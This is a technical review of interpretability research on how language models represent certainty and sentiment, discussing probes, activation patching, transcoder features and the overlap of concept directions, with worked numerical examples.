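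The significance tests make the result look stronger than the fit does. Beating shuffled data only requires that the layers that matter for one quantity tend to matter for the other. When the researchers removed one layer at a time, R squared was negative in six of the 38 cases, meaning the prediction did worse than using the average accuracy. For Llama 2 13B on the WebQuestions dataset, R squared was −0.78, yet the result was significant at p < 0.0001. The paper reports a median of 0.33 for this test, which may be too low, since the 38 values it lists have a median of about 0.52. In the test with random groups, the median was 0.20, though noise in the estimates would lower that figure even if the components were identical.

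Removing a layer can also damage the model more generally. Teplica and colleagues note that a model can become unable to write coherent text without some early or late MLPs. Accuracy then drops sharply, and the probe receives an activation unlike any it was trained on. Because the prediction uses the absolute change in p, the change counts in favour of shared circuits even if the probe's confidence rises as the answers get worse.

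A good fit may be weak evidence about certainty. On part of the ARC science questions, the probe for Llama 2 13B had a balanced accuracy of 50%, no better than guessing, yet the prediction based on it reached an R squared of 0.84, the second highest of the 38. The probe may still have ranked the questions slightly better than chance, but it contained little usable information about which answers were right.

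### What a last-layer probe has to share with the answer

The main objection to the *SCIURus* experiments is that the probe reads the same last-layer vector from which the model computes its next-token probabilities. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a sequence in which component outputs determine the activation, the activation determines the token probabilities, and the probabilities determine the distribution over meanings. Each step can lose information but cannot add any, so any information that affects the answer must pass through the vector that the probe reads.

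This makes part of the agreement automatic. Restoring the full activation at the final position in the last layer returns both p and m to their original values, whatever the probe measures. Restoring an activation that nothing later depends on leaves both at their erased values. The prediction fits perfectly in both cases, so only partial recoveries can distinguish shared circuits from separate ones.

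The results are still informative despite this objection, because the probe and the unembedding matrix read different directions of that vector. A component could write along the probe's direction and barely affect the answer, much as an entropy neuron changes the vector's length without changing the leading token. Ablating such a component would change p while barely changing m. Teplica and colleagues found differences of this kind. Most interventions changed the probe's output more than the answer, and information about the two often reached the final position through attention heads in different layers.

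A stronger test would repeat the experiments with a probe for something unrelated to certainty, such as whether the subject is a person or a company. Erasing "Google Street View" removes that information too, and restoring the name would bring it back at many of the same positions. If the unrelated probe matched the answer as well as P(IK) does, the results would show only that P(IK) and the answer both depend on information about the subject. This control matters because other experiments found that correctness probes work largely by detecting which questions are hard.

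The tracing experiment also left out the cases where certainty and correctness differ most. It used only questions where the model gave the right answer's first token a probability above 5%. This excluded confident mistakes, such as one model's answer about which instrument Terence Blanchard plays. In some of those cases, the probe seemed to follow the path of the wrong answer. Certainty and correctness also differed on an included question about who owns Google Street View. Restoring only the word "Google" made the right answer less likely than when the whole name was missing, but the probe indicated more confidence.

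On this account, certainty is a by-product of retrieval that a probe can read. Kumaran and colleagues call an account "first-order" if confidence comes from the same signals as the decision. They propose that Gemma's reported confidence comes from a separate evaluation instead. The two accounts are compatible, because the *SCIURus* probe reads the model before it answers and Gemma's evaluation happens afterwards. A by-product counts as a feature only if the model uses it. The probe reads the last layer, so no later layer can use its direction at that position. To show that certainty is a feature, experiments would have to find the same information earlier in the model and show that changing it affects the output.

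### Components behind reported confidence

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, reached a different result for reported confidence. They had Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B answer factual questions and then rate their confidence from 0 to 99. They then replaced confidently wrong answers in the conversation with the right ones. When this sharply reduced the model's preference for high ratings, they used a fast approximation of activation patching to score each component's contribution. The high-scoring components were mostly in the middle and later layers, and within each model they were largely the same across all three datasets.

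For Qwen on PopQA, the same method identified the components that contribute most to retrieving the answer. The two top-ten lists share three components, an overlap of 0.18 when measured as shared components divided by all components on either list. Two random selections of ten from Qwen's 612 attention heads and MLPs would share 0.16 components on average, so the circuits are mostly different but probably not independent.

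The components behind the ratings also seem insensitive to whether an answer is true. When Qwen had wrongly called Henry Feilden an architect, the researchers replaced that answer with "politician", which is right, and also with "priest" and "board game". Across all the cases, replacing the model's answer reduced the gap between the average logits for high and low ratings by 8.5 when the new answer was true, 7.7 when it was plausible but wrong, and 8.7 when it was an unrelated phrase of similar length. The model apparently gives high ratings to the answer it chose, whether or not that answer is right. Zhao and colleagues suggest that these components may push ratings up by default. Their comparison of circuits covers one small model and one dataset, but it is a reason not to extend the *SCIURus* conclusion from P(IK) to the confidence that models report.

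### Assertion as the default, hedging as an override

Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (*Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, 2026) propose that certainty is a model's default, and that the model hedges only when a small set of internal signals overrides it. They studied Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, without letting it write out its reasoning first. They gave it 450 short logic stories from Li and colleagues' work on epistemic language. In one, a pencil is in the red, white or blue box. The pencil is in the blue box if the story rules out red and white, but only might be there if the story rules out white alone. The clues determine the answer in 150 stories and leave it uncertain in the other 300.

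The model expressed its certainty in three formats. It almost always sounded certain when the clues settled the answer, but it often did so when they left the answer open:

| Format | Reply that counts as uncertain | Stories with an open answer in which the model was wrongly certain |
|---|---|---|
| Completing a sentence such as "The pencil ..." | "might", "could" or a similar hedge | 14% |
| Answering, with the option to abstain | "I don't know" | 27% |
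| Rating from 1 to 5 | Any rating below 5 | 80% |

The figure for sentences leaves out 61 replies in which the model listed all the possible boxes or repeated the clues.

The researchers used transcoders to find the source of the hedges. A single MLP neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. A transcoder is a second network trained to reproduce an MLP's output from the same input. It has many more hidden units than the MLP, but training allows only a few to be active at once, so each unit, called a transcoder feature, tends to respond to something more specific. The transcoder only approximates the MLP, so conclusions about the model drawn from these features depend on how good the approximation is.

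Mazzaccara and colleagues looked for transcoder features in layers 20 to 29 that were more active in one kind of story than in the other and also pushed the output in the matching direction. They measured the push as each feature's contribution to the difference between the logits of "is" or "did" and those of "might" or "could". They ranked the features by both criteria and chose the top 20 for certainty and the top 20 for uncertainty.

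The features specific to uncertain stories supplied most of the push towards "might" or "could", and the strongest 15 accounted for half of it. The features specific to certain stories contributed almost nothing to "is". Many features active in both kinds of story supported that word instead. When the model wrongly asserted an answer, only 44% of the uncertainty features were active, and those were weaker than usual.

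The researchers then changed the activations of the selected features while the model wrote:

| Intervention | Cases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply 20 uncertainty features by 2.5 or more | 34 assertions that should have been hedged | 32 corrected |
| Multiply the same features by 3 | 82 answers that should have been "I don't know" | 30 corrected |
| Multiply the same features by 3 | 241 ratings of 5 that should have been lower | 1 corrected |
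| Set the same features to zero | 206 correct hedges | Correct hedging fell from 99% to 0% |
| Set 20 certainty features to zero | 150 correct assertions | All still correct |

Suppressing the uncertainty features more strongly had a larger effect. With these features at half their normal strength, the model hedged correctly in 39% of cases. Suppressing 20 random features changed nothing in either kind of story.

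These results show that the 20 uncertainty features control whether Qwen hedges in this task. It is less clear whether boosting them corrects the model's judgement, because the researchers boosted them only where the model had been too certain, and there a push towards doubt could only help. To show that it does, they would also need to boost the features in stories with a settled answer and check that the model still said "is". The intervention might pass that test, since multiplying an inactive feature by 3 leaves it at zero.

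Removing the 20 certainty features had no visible effect on the answer, which fits the idea that assertion is a default that needs no dedicated features. However, the method had already shown that these features contribute almost nothing to "is", so removing them was unlikely to change the answer. Certainty could also depend on so many overlapping features that losing 20 makes no visible difference. Researchers could help distinguish a default from this redundancy by giving the model a story with no clues. If assertion is the default, the model should still tend to output "is", unless the lack of clues activates the uncertainty features.

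### Certainty or word frequency?

"Is" is far more common than "might", and this alone could produce the asymmetry. Suppose that "is" starts with a logit 3 points higher than "might" because it is the usual continuation of "The pencil". In an uncertain story, 20 features add 5 points to "might", so it wins by 2. Without them, "is" wins by 3. In a certain story, another 20 features add 1 point to "is". Removing them reduces its lead from 4 points to 3, so the answer stays the same. The hedge then looks like an override and the assertion like a default, even though the difference comes only from how common the two words are.

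The choice of features adds to this problem. Mazzaccara and colleagues selected them partly for their effect on the logits of "might" and "could", so suppressing them was bound to make those words less likely. Automatically generated labels for the most influential features include "variations of could" and "possibility".

Other results suggest that the features represent more than these words. Boosting them also made the model say "I don't know" more often, although that phrase was not used to select them. In translated versions of the uncertain stories, boosting the features found in English raised the share of correct replies from 44% to 57% in Italian and from 64% to 71% in Chinese. On questions from Lepori and colleagues' work on plausible events, boosting the features changed whole phrases. Asked whether someone could chop a carrot with a sword, the model went from calling it "certainly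 possible" to calling it "an unusual and impractical scenario". Boosting corrected only 37% of errors on abstention, compared with 94% on modal verbs, so the features may combine a general signal of doubt with a preference for particular words.

This evidence supports an uncertainty feature better than it supports certainty as the default. The plain verb is probably more common in Italian and Chinese too, so translation does not remove the difference in frequency. A direct control would repeat the experiment with a common and a rare word that express equal certainty, such as "is" and "lies" in "The pencil lies in the blue box". If suppressing 20 features turned "lies" into "is", but no set of 20 turned "is" into "lies", frequency would be enough to explain the pattern. Researchers could also reverse the frequencies by asking the model to express certainty with a rare word like "undoubtedly"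 and doubt with a common one like "maybe".

The ratings hardly changed, possibly because reported confidence depends on other components, as Zhao and colleagues' results suggest. But in the cases the model got wrong, it gave a rating of 5 an average probability of 0.95, so the features could have lowered that probability without changing the rating. Measuring the change in the logits would show whether the features affect the ratings at all. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments with larger reasoning models, a direction derived from ratings changed how firmly the models worded their reasoning, so reported confidence and firmness of wording are not separate in every model.

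If the default account is right, uncertainty is a feature and certainty is only its absence. A difference in means would not reveal this. Suppose that activations in certain cases average b, and that doubt adds a vector u:

d = (mean over certain examples) − (mean over uncertain examples) = b − (b + u) = −u

If the model represents only doubt, with certain examples at b and uncertain ones at b + u, a probe along d would still separate the two groups perfectly and look like a certainty scale. Adding d to an uncertain example would remove the doubt, but adding it to a certain one would subtract doubt that isn't there, giving b − u, an activation the model may never produce on its own. Examples with different degrees of certainty and doubt would distinguish this case from a true scale. On a true scale, "is", "is clearly" and "is beyond question" should lie at increasing distances along d. If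 only doubt is represented, all three should lie close to b, while "might" and "could conceivably" spread out along u.

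## How sentiment is represented, and where words of doubt fall

Researchers have looked for sentiment in language models with the same methods they use for certainty, and have found clearer results. The usual reference is *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023), which covers GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of small open models with 85 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The published version, *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* (2024), adds tests on other models.

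### A direction from templated film reviews

Tigges and colleagues started with short reviews written to a fixed template, such as "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it. Conclusion: This movie is". Replacing "incredible" and "enjoyed" with "horrible" and "hated" changes the likely next word from "great" to "terrible". They recorded the residual stream at the adjective and derived a sentiment direction in five ways.

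In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the five sentiment directions had pairwise cosine similarities of 0.73 to 0.99. The directions from logistic regression and the difference in means, two methods that often disagree in work on certainty, had a similarity of 0.99. Agreement was weaker in some of the models added later, with a low of 0.30 in StableLM 3B. At the first layer, the vector at an adjective still mostly reflects the word itself, so the agreement shows that positive and negative adjectives differ consistently, but not how a model represents the sentiment of a whole sentence.

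The next test used patching. For each pair of reviews with opposite sentiment, the researchers replaced only the component along the direction with its value from the other review, then checked whether the model's prediction flipped. They used templated reviews with new adjectives and 460 pairs of phrases from real reviews in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, whose phrases people had labelled. They kept only phrases that Pythia 1.4B classified correctly. The table gives the result at the best layer for each method:

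| Method | How it finds the direction | Flipped, templated reviews | Flipped, real reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | Subtracts the average negative activation from the average positive one | 82% | 17% |
| k-means | Sorts unlabelled activations into two clusters and subtracts their centres | 73% | 15% |
| Logistic regression | Uses the weights of a trained probe | 86% | 17% |
| Principal component analysis | Takes the main axis of variation | 73% | 12% |
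| Distributed alignment search (DAS) | Searches for the direction whose patching changes the output most | 100% | 53.5% |
| Random direction | | 0% | 0.6% |

The 53.5% figure became the best-known result, but it applies only to DAS. Because DAS selects a direction for its effect on the output, it is also the method most likely to find one that the model doesn't normally use. Its success on real reviews is evidence against this, since it was trained only on templates. When the researchers let DAS use two or three dimensions instead of one, it flipped fewer real reviews (49% and 39%), so the extra dimensions probably captured peculiarities of the templates.

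For an ablation test, they chose real reviews that contained a comma and that Pythia 2.8B classified correctly. Deleting the DAS direction at every token and layer lowered accuracy from 100% to 62%. Since guessing gives 50%, the loss of above-chance accuracy was:

(100 − 62) / (100 − 50) = 0.76

Deleting random directions changed accuracy by less than one point. On longer reviews from IMDB, deleting the sentiment direction lowered accuracy from 100% to 57%, a loss of 86% of the model's above-chance accuracy. These results are good evidence that the model uses the direction, although accuracy started at 100% only because the test left out every review the model got wrong.

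### The circuit in GPT-2 small

Tigges and colleagues also traced how GPT-2 small completes the templated reviews. They used path patching, a form of activation patching that changes only what one component passes to another, and found nine attention heads that do most of the work:

1. Three heads in layers 6 and 7 copy sentiment from the adjective and the verb to the second "movie", in "This movie is".
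2. Two heads in layers 8 and 9 carry it from there to the last token, "is", where the model predicts the next word.
3. Three heads in layers 10 and 11 carry sentiment to "is" directly from the adjective and verb.
4. One further head in layer 9 draws on both the adjective and the second "movie".

The word "movie" has no sentiment of its own, so the model uses its position to store a summary. The newline after an answer seems to serve a similar purpose in Gemma's confidence ratings. In real reviews, commas also store summaries. Deleting the sentiment direction only at commas lowered Pythia's accuracy from 100% to 82%, nearly half the loss from deleting it everywhere. Replacing the entire activation at each comma with an average lowered accuracy by 19 points, only one more than deleting the direction alone, so most of the information at the commas that was useful for this task lay along the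 sentiment direction.

The model relied more on these summaries when more text followed the phrases they summarized. In stories where one character loves parties and another hates them, the researchers patched either the phrases that state the preference or the full stops after them. Patching the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of patching the phrases when no irrelevant tokens were added, but 1.15 times the effect when 22 followed each phrase.

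When the researchers patched the nine-head circuit at the adjective and verb, changing whole activations flipped 97% of predictions, and changing only the sentiment direction flipped 58%. The direction therefore accounts for most, but not all, of what the circuit transmits. The analysis covers one template and leaves out the MLPs, which Tigges and colleagues suspect handle much of the negation.

### "Doubt", "uncertain" and "hesitate"

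Tigges and colleagues tested how negation changes a word's position along the sentiment direction by giving GPT-2 small the text "You never fail. Don't doubt it. I am not uncertain." In the first layers, "fail", "doubt" and "uncertain" all lay on the negative side, but a few layers later they had moved to the positive side. The published version of the paper replaces the last sentence with "I don't like you", and "like" moved in the negative direction. Tigges and colleagues then measured the positions of 27 negated words at layers 1 and 10. Between 78% and 100% of the words changed sides, depending on how the sentiment direction had been found.

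Tigges and colleagues also looked for MLP neurons whose output weights point along the sentiment direction. One such neuron, in layer 3, responds to "hesitate" after a negation, as in "I would not hesitate". An attention head in layer 1 helps the neuron distinguish this from "I would always hesitate" by linking "hesitate" to the word before it when that word is "not". The neuron's output shifts the model's representation of sentiment, although the text that activates it might suggest that it detects confidence. They describe the neuron findings as anecdotal.

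A related pattern appears in a much larger model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had the model write stories about characters feeling 171 different emotions, and computed a direction for each emotion from the activations. They then calculated which output tokens each direction makes more or less likely. "Supposedly", "presumably" and "allegedly" were among the five tokens that the "loving" direction made least likely, and "presumably" was among the bottom five for "inspired". These hedges often express distrust as well as doubt, which may be why the "loving" direction makes them less likely.

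A certainty probe trained on such words can learn sentiment by mistake. Suppose that activations have only two entries, the first for sentiment and the second for certainty. "Confident" lies at (1, 1) and "doubtful" at (−1, −1), so the difference in means is:

d = (1, 1) − (−1, −1) = (2, 2)

This direction separates the training words perfectly. Now take a flat condemnation, "The film was terrible", at (−3, 1), and hedged praise, "The film might be wonderful", at (3, −1). Their scores are:

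flat condemnation: 2 · (−3) + 2 · 1 = −4

hedged praise: 2 · 3 + 2 · (−1) = 4

The probe rates the hedged sentence as more certain. Logistic regression would do no better, because the two entries always change together in the training data, so the label could refer to either.

Adding negated examples would not separate certainty from sentiment, because "not uncertain" is both more certain and more positive than "uncertain". Negation also makes the choice of layer important, since a probe applied to "uncertain" in the first layer will probably register doubt even when "not" comes before it. Only a later layer can reflect the whole phrase. Modal verbs such as "may" and "might" express little evaluation of their own, so probes trained on them should be less affected by sentiment than probes trained on "doubt" and "uncertain".

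### Early and late layers

"Doubt" moves from one side to the other, which suggests that a model first represents the sentiment of words and then adjusts it for context. *Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-2* (Hatua, 2025) tested this idea by patching activations in each of GPT-2's 12 layers. A linear probe on the final layer, which was 95% accurate, measured how much each patch changed the sentiment.

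When Hatua swapped a positive word for a negative one and patched at that word, the effects were strongest in the first four layers. They also hardly depended on the rest of the sentence there, with a variability across contexts of 0.038, compared with 0.356 in the later layers. Hatua then tested 8,000 pairs of sentences that differed in negation, sarcasm, intensity and other respects. The effect peaked in the last layer for about half of the types of change and in the first three layers for the others, contrary to the prediction that these effects would peak in the middle of the network. Layers 8 to 11 accounted for 46% of the total effect, layers 4 to 7 for 39% and layers 0 to 3 for 15%.

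The early result fits the observation that "doubt" starts out negative whatever comes before it. The late result is harder to interpret because some of the pairs meant to test context only replaced one word with another, such as "fine" with "bad", and these also peaked in the last layer. The same kind of swap peaked at the start of the network in the other experiment, and context cannot explain that difference. The measurement may explain it, because the probe reads the final layer and a patch just before that layer leaves little later computation to weaken the effect. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that GPT-2 handles negation mainly in its last layers.

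The layer at which a model represents sentiment may also depend on whether the sentiment is positive or negative. *Negative Before Positive* used patching on open models and located negative outcomes in early layers and positive ones in middle to late layers. If that holds generally, a single direction with two ends describes the stored result better than the process that produces it. Tigges and colleagues had already noted that the geometry is ambiguous. They found a direction, x, that marks evaluative words, whether positive or negative. If y is the sentiment direction, positive words lie towards x + y and negative words towards x − y, so sentiment can equally well be described with two directions, one positive and one negative.

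### Sentiment beyond one direction

Positive and negative texts usually differ in topic and style as well as in sentiment. To control for this, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, used 221 events, such as a restaurant changing the time of a reservation, each with a good and a bad outcome. GPT-4o described both outcomes in four tones and for four audiences, which gave 3,536 texts. In a Llama, a Mistral and a Gemma model, the researchers subtracted the activation for each negative text from the activation for its positive partner. They averaged these differences over the training events to get the shared sentiment direction.

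On new events, the average difference for each group of texts lay close to this direction, with a median cosine similarity of 0.95 to 0.98. For single pairs, however, the shared direction accounted for only 17% to 30% of the squared length of the difference. At a share of 19%, for example, the part of the difference outside the shared direction is still √(1 − 0.19) = 0.90 times as long as the whole. Both results can hold because averaging over many events cancels what is peculiar to each pair. A high cosine between averages is therefore weak evidence that a direction describes a single text well.

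Part of the remainder depended on tone and audience. After deleting the shared direction, Du and colleagues could still identify a text's tone and audience more often than with shuffled labels. Deleting three further dimensions reduced their measures of this structure to between 46% and 64% of the original values, while deleting three random dimensions barely changed them. They also steered Llama along the tone directions after removing their overlap with sentiment. A judge model chose the steered text as the better match for the intended tone in 92.8% of comparisons, and 98.7% of the steered texts kept the right sentiment. These results show that tone affects how the models represent sentiment, but they don't measure how much of the remainder tone explains. Much of the rest may reflect the particular words of each text.

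An accurate probe doesn't guarantee that a new sample would give the same direction, so it is also useful to repeat the estimate on separate events. The main test in *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) compares directions estimated from separate sets of pleased and annoyed messages in English, Hausa and Yoruba.

Sentiment also overlaps with more specific emotions. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) computed directions for four positive and four negative emotions in two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters. Together, the eight directions accounted for 41% to 67% of the squared length of a sentiment direction, compared with about 1% or less for random directions. A probe given only a tweet's position along these eight directions classified it as positive or negative with 89% and 91%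 accuracy in the two models, compared with 92% and 93% when given the full activation.

Removing the emotion directions at one layer lowered the models' own accuracy on tweets by 9.3 and 9.7 points. That is about a quarter of their above-chance accuracy, much less than the 76% lost in Pythia, where the researchers deleted the sentiment direction in every layer. Removing the emotion directions also changed the activations far more than removing random directions did, so Khan and colleagues scaled the removal down until both changes were equally large. Removing the emotion directions then lowered accuracy on tweets by 2.4 and 1.1 points more than removing random ones. On film reviews, the differences were 0.7 and 0.6 points, and neither remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

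The matched test is strict. The measured size of the change grows with the square of the fraction removed, so the reported averages imply that the test removed only about 40% of the emotion component in the smaller model and 20% in the larger. The small losses therefore don't show that emotion directions matter little for sentiment. They also don't show that emotion has a role of its own, because the emotion directions overlap so much with sentiment.

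A low cosine can be misleading, as one of Khan and colleagues' measurements shows. The difference between their positive and negative emotion directions had cosines of only 0.08 and 0.17 with the sentiment direction for tweets. These rose to 0.72 and 0.66 after they removed from the emotion directions a single axis that accounted for over 99% of the variation in neutral text.

### Why sentiment was easier to pin down

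People largely agree on which words are positive, and the models' activations match their judgements well. In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) derived two axes from emotion directions in Llama 3.1 8B, one for how pleasant an emotion is and one for how intense it is. Positions along the pleasantness axis correlated at 0.71 with human ratings of 44,728 single words, but those along the intensity axis correlated at only 0.23. Sun and colleagues say this is because intensity depends on the situation, while pleasantness is a fairly stable part of a word's meaning. Certainty also depends on the situation, as the varied uses of "I'm sure" show.

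Sentiment also has clear opposites. Replacing "loves" with "hates" reverses it and leaves the rest of the sentence unchanged. The opposite of "The scan shows a fracture" could be "The scan shows no fracture", which is just as certain, or "The scan may show a fracture", which is less certain. On the event factuality scale, doubt is in the middle, so a direction fitted to the two ends would capture truth or negation instead of certainty.

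Finally, sentiment often determines the next word. After "This movie is", a model has to choose between words like "great" and "terrible", so Tigges and colleagues could measure how each attention head affected that choice. A hedge seldom restricts the next word so tightly. Researchers can force a choice between "is" and "might", as Mazzaccara and colleagues did, but then the result also depends on how common each word is. Tigges and colleagues averaged over sets of common positive and negative words so that they did not rely on a single pair.

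## Whether certainty and sentiment have separate circuits

No published study appears to have traced the circuits for certainty and for sentiment in the same model and compared them. The closest work compares directions, or finds a single direction that seems to represent both confidence and approval, which is only indirect evidence about circuits.

### What separate circuits would require

Certainty and sentiment have separate circuits if researchers can damage a model's ability to detect either one without damaging its ability to detect the other. Removing one set of attention heads and MLPs would stop the model from telling certain claims from doubtful ones but leave it able to tell praise from criticism. Removing a second set would have the opposite effect. Psychologists call such a pair of results a double dissociation.

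Removing a component may impair one task and spare the other, but this alone is weak evidence of separate circuits, because performance on a harder task may be easier to disrupt. Suppose a model correctly answers 95% of yes-or-no questions about sentiment and 70% of those about certainty. Removing a head that both tasks use might lower its accuracy to 85% and 50%. The model would lose 22% of its above-chance accuracy on sentiment and all of it on certainty, so the head would look specific to certainty. Finding other components whose removal impairs sentiment but spares certainty would rule out difficulty as the explanation.

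The experiment also needs a control task, since removing components that process every word would impair almost any ability. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025) used one in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*. They copied activations between descriptions of events and checked whether Llama 3.2 1B's answer switched to the other event's emotion. Copying attention outputs worked best around layers 9 to 11 of 16. In the control task, where the model had to name the first word of a description, the last layers mattered most, so the middle layers are not equally important for every task. But each layer contains many attention heads, so certainty and sentiment could both depend on layers 9 to 11 and still use different heads.

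Directions at right angles would not be enough, because one attention head can write along both. It could pick up two numbers from earlier tokens, a for how certain a claim is and b for how favourable it is, and add this vector to the residual stream:

a·c + b·s

A single attention head can write along both the certainty direction and the sentiment direction, and removing it would damage the model's ability to handle both certainty and sentiment. Two different heads can also write along the same direction.

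Researchers have already done parts of the experiment, but in different models. Tigges and colleagues identified nine heads that handle sentiment in GPT-2 small, and Mazzaccara and colleagues found 20 transcoder features that control hedging in Qwen3-4B. Suppressing those 20 features while Qwen judges film reviews would test whether its sentiment judgments depend on them, which is half of the dissociation.

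### Comparing a thousand directions

In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) computed directions in the same models for 1,036 concepts, including several about certainty and many about emotions. They used over two million short stories, written in five languages by two language models. Each concept was paired with an opposite, such as "admitting uncertainty" with "feigning certainty", and the stories came in pairs that shared a setup but illustrated opposite concepts. The researchers averaged the activations over each story after its first 50 tokens, then computed each direction as the difference in means between the two sides.

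Some of the resulting directions lie very close together. In Qwen3-8B, the direction for warmth as opposed to coldness has a cosine of 0.943 with the one for empathy as opposed to indifference. To find out whether such neighbours differ by more than sampling noise, the researchers used a split-half test:

1. They divided each concept's stories into two halves, with 500 stories per side in each, and computed a direction from each half.
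2. They measured noise by comparing the two directions for the same concept. The median cosine was 0.994 to 0.995, which they adjusted upwards because the full set of stories is twice as large.
3. They compared each concept with its nearest neighbour, taking the two directions from different halves so that shared sampling errors could not make them look more alike.
4. They converted both cosines to distances, using the sine of the angle, and divided the distance to the neighbour by the noise.

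The ratio exceeded 2.4 for every concept in all three models tested. As a rough example, suppose the directions from the two halves of a concept's sample have a cosine of 0.994. The usual correction for doubling a sample raises this to 0.997, which gives a sine of 0.08. A neighbouring concept with a cosine of 0.943 has a sine of 0.33, about four times the noise. Warmth and empathy therefore count as different directions even though they nearly coincide. Passing this test shows only that two directions are not identical, which is much weaker than showing that certainty and sentiment are independent.

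Scherbakov and colleagues also looked for a few directions, called modes, that account for most of the variation among the 1,036. In Llama 3.1 8B, the largest mode contrasts earning trust with breaking it, and collaboration with sabotage. The researchers call it valence, meaning how good or bad something is. The fifth largest, which they call epistemic humility, has a cosine similarity of 0.70 with the direction from "certainty claim" to "uncertainty note". The other two models have closely matching modes.

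Valence and epistemic humility are at right angles because the method always places modes that way. A particular certainty direction could still overlap with valence. If it has a cosine of 0.70 with another mode, that mode accounts for 0.70², or 0.49, of its squared length. The remaining 0.51 could all lie along valence, so its cosine with valence could be anywhere from −√0.51 to √0.51, or about −0.71 to 0.71. The valence mode also differs from sentiment in reviews. A direction separating five-star from one-star Amazon reviews had a cosine of only about 0.3 with the average of all the concept directions, which closely follows the valence mode.

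The choice of opposites may also add approval of honesty to a direction built from such stories. "Appropriate hedging" is better behaviour than "unwarranted assertion", and admitting uncertainty is better than feigning certainty. Stories in which both the confident and the doubtful character behave well would avoid this problem.

One result does point to a difference between certainty and sentiment. The researchers presented the same stories in several prompt formats and measured how much each direction changed. The direction for "calibrated certainty" as opposed to "false precision" was among the least stable, while directions for comforting, violence and optimism were among the most stable. They attribute this to style, since changing the format changes the register of the text. Directions for certainty may therefore depend more than directions for emotion on how a text presents its content.

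### Uncertainty during reasoning

Scherbakov and colleagues also tracked two uncertainty directions through Qwen3-8B's written reasoning on 500 mathematics problems and 198 science questions. Correct and incorrect solutions started at similar levels of uncertainty. Uncertainty then stayed lower in the correct solutions and fell sharply near the end, while the incorrect ones showed no comparable drop. But 63 of the 127 incorrect solutions never reached a final answer, which may partly explain the difference.

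A sentiment direction might change in the same way, because a solution that is going well tends to contain approving language as well as confident language. But when a model becomes sure that an approach has failed, certainty should rise while sentiment falls, so solutions that contain a clear refutation would be a good test of whether the two are separate.

The study's coding experiments show why ordinary failures are less useful for separating certainty from sentiment. The researchers gave models programming tasks with tests that no program could pass while following the instructions. As the failures accumulated, activation along the fear direction rose in all three models. Fear is unpleasant and usually concerns an uncertain outcome, so the rise could reflect either negative sentiment or uncertainty.

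### Emotional and logical assertiveness

Tsujimura and Tagade (2025), in *LLM Assertiveness can be Mechanistically Decomposed into Emotional and Logical Components*, tried to split assertiveness into parts. They used 645 texts that people had rated for assertiveness, drawn from persuasive arguments, news comments, online debates and scientific findings. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B to predict the ratings, so the representation they studied may be partly a product of this training.

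The researchers split the texts by rating at the cut-off where the two groups' activations differed most. This put 620 texts in the low group and only 25 in the high group, and the separation was clearest in layers 5 and 6 of 16. They then drew a t-SNE map, a two-dimensional picture that places similar activations near each other. The 25 highly assertive texts formed two clusters, which the researchers labelled "emotional" and "logical" based on ChatGPT's summaries.

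For each cluster, they computed a vector, removed it from the activations and measured the error in the predicted ratings. Removing the emotional vector made predictions worse for all kinds of low-assertive text and for emotional high-assertive text. Removing the logical vector mainly affected predictions for logical high-assertive text.

Tsujimura and Tagade conclude that assertiveness consists of two orthogonal components. A t-SNE map cannot show that the components are orthogonal, because t-SNE distorts angles. The removal results are also uneven, since only the logical vector had a specific effect. The emotional vector may contain assertiveness in general, or it may account for more of the variation in the activations. The two clusters contain only 25 texts in total, so moving a few texts from one cluster to the other could change both vectors.

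The two clusters also do not correspond to certainty and sentiment. The researchers had expected one cluster for certainty and one for persuasion, but the logical cluster overlapped only partly with expressions of certainty, which had little influence on the predictions, and both clusters contain ways of being persuasive. The experiment measured only the ability to predict assertiveness, so it could not show that a model can lose the ability to recognize certainty while still recognizing sentiment.

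### How unbalanced data make directions overlap

Even an imperfect correlation between certainty and praise in a dataset can tilt the certainty direction estimated from it towards sentiment. Suppose the model represents certainty and sentiment along perpendicular unit vectors, c and s. Certain examples lie at +1 along c and uncertain ones at −1, while positive examples lie at +1 along s and negative ones at −1, so the two properties are equally strong.

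Now suppose that 80% of the certain examples and 40% of the uncertain ones are positive. The average position along s is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 for certain examples and 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 for uncertain ones. The difference in means is:

d = (c + 0.6s) − (−c − 0.2s) = 2c + 0.8s

cosine of d and s = 0.8 / √(2² + 0.8²) = 0.37

A cosine of 0.37 is far higher than two random directions would produce in a model with thousands of dimensions, even though the true certainty and sentiment directions are orthogonal. If sentiment were twice as strong as certainty, the cosine would be 0.62.

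The overlap grows when researchers compute both directions from the same examples. If the examples include equal numbers of certain and uncertain texts, two thirds of the positive texts and a quarter of the negative texts are certain. The estimated sentiment direction is then 2s + 0.83c, and its cosine with the estimated certainty direction is 0.70.

If the same share of certain and uncertain examples is positive, the terms in s cancel, even if that share is not half. The difference in means is then 2c, and its cosine with sentiment is 0.

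Unbalanced data can also hide a real overlap. Suppose that the true cosine between c and s is 0.4 and that the proportions are reversed, so that 40% of certain examples and 80% of uncertain ones are positive. The difference in means is 2c − 0.8s. Its dot product with s is 2 · 0.4 − 0.8 = 0, so the measured cosine is also 0. A low cosine is therefore as hard to interpret as a high one until researchers have checked the balance of the data.

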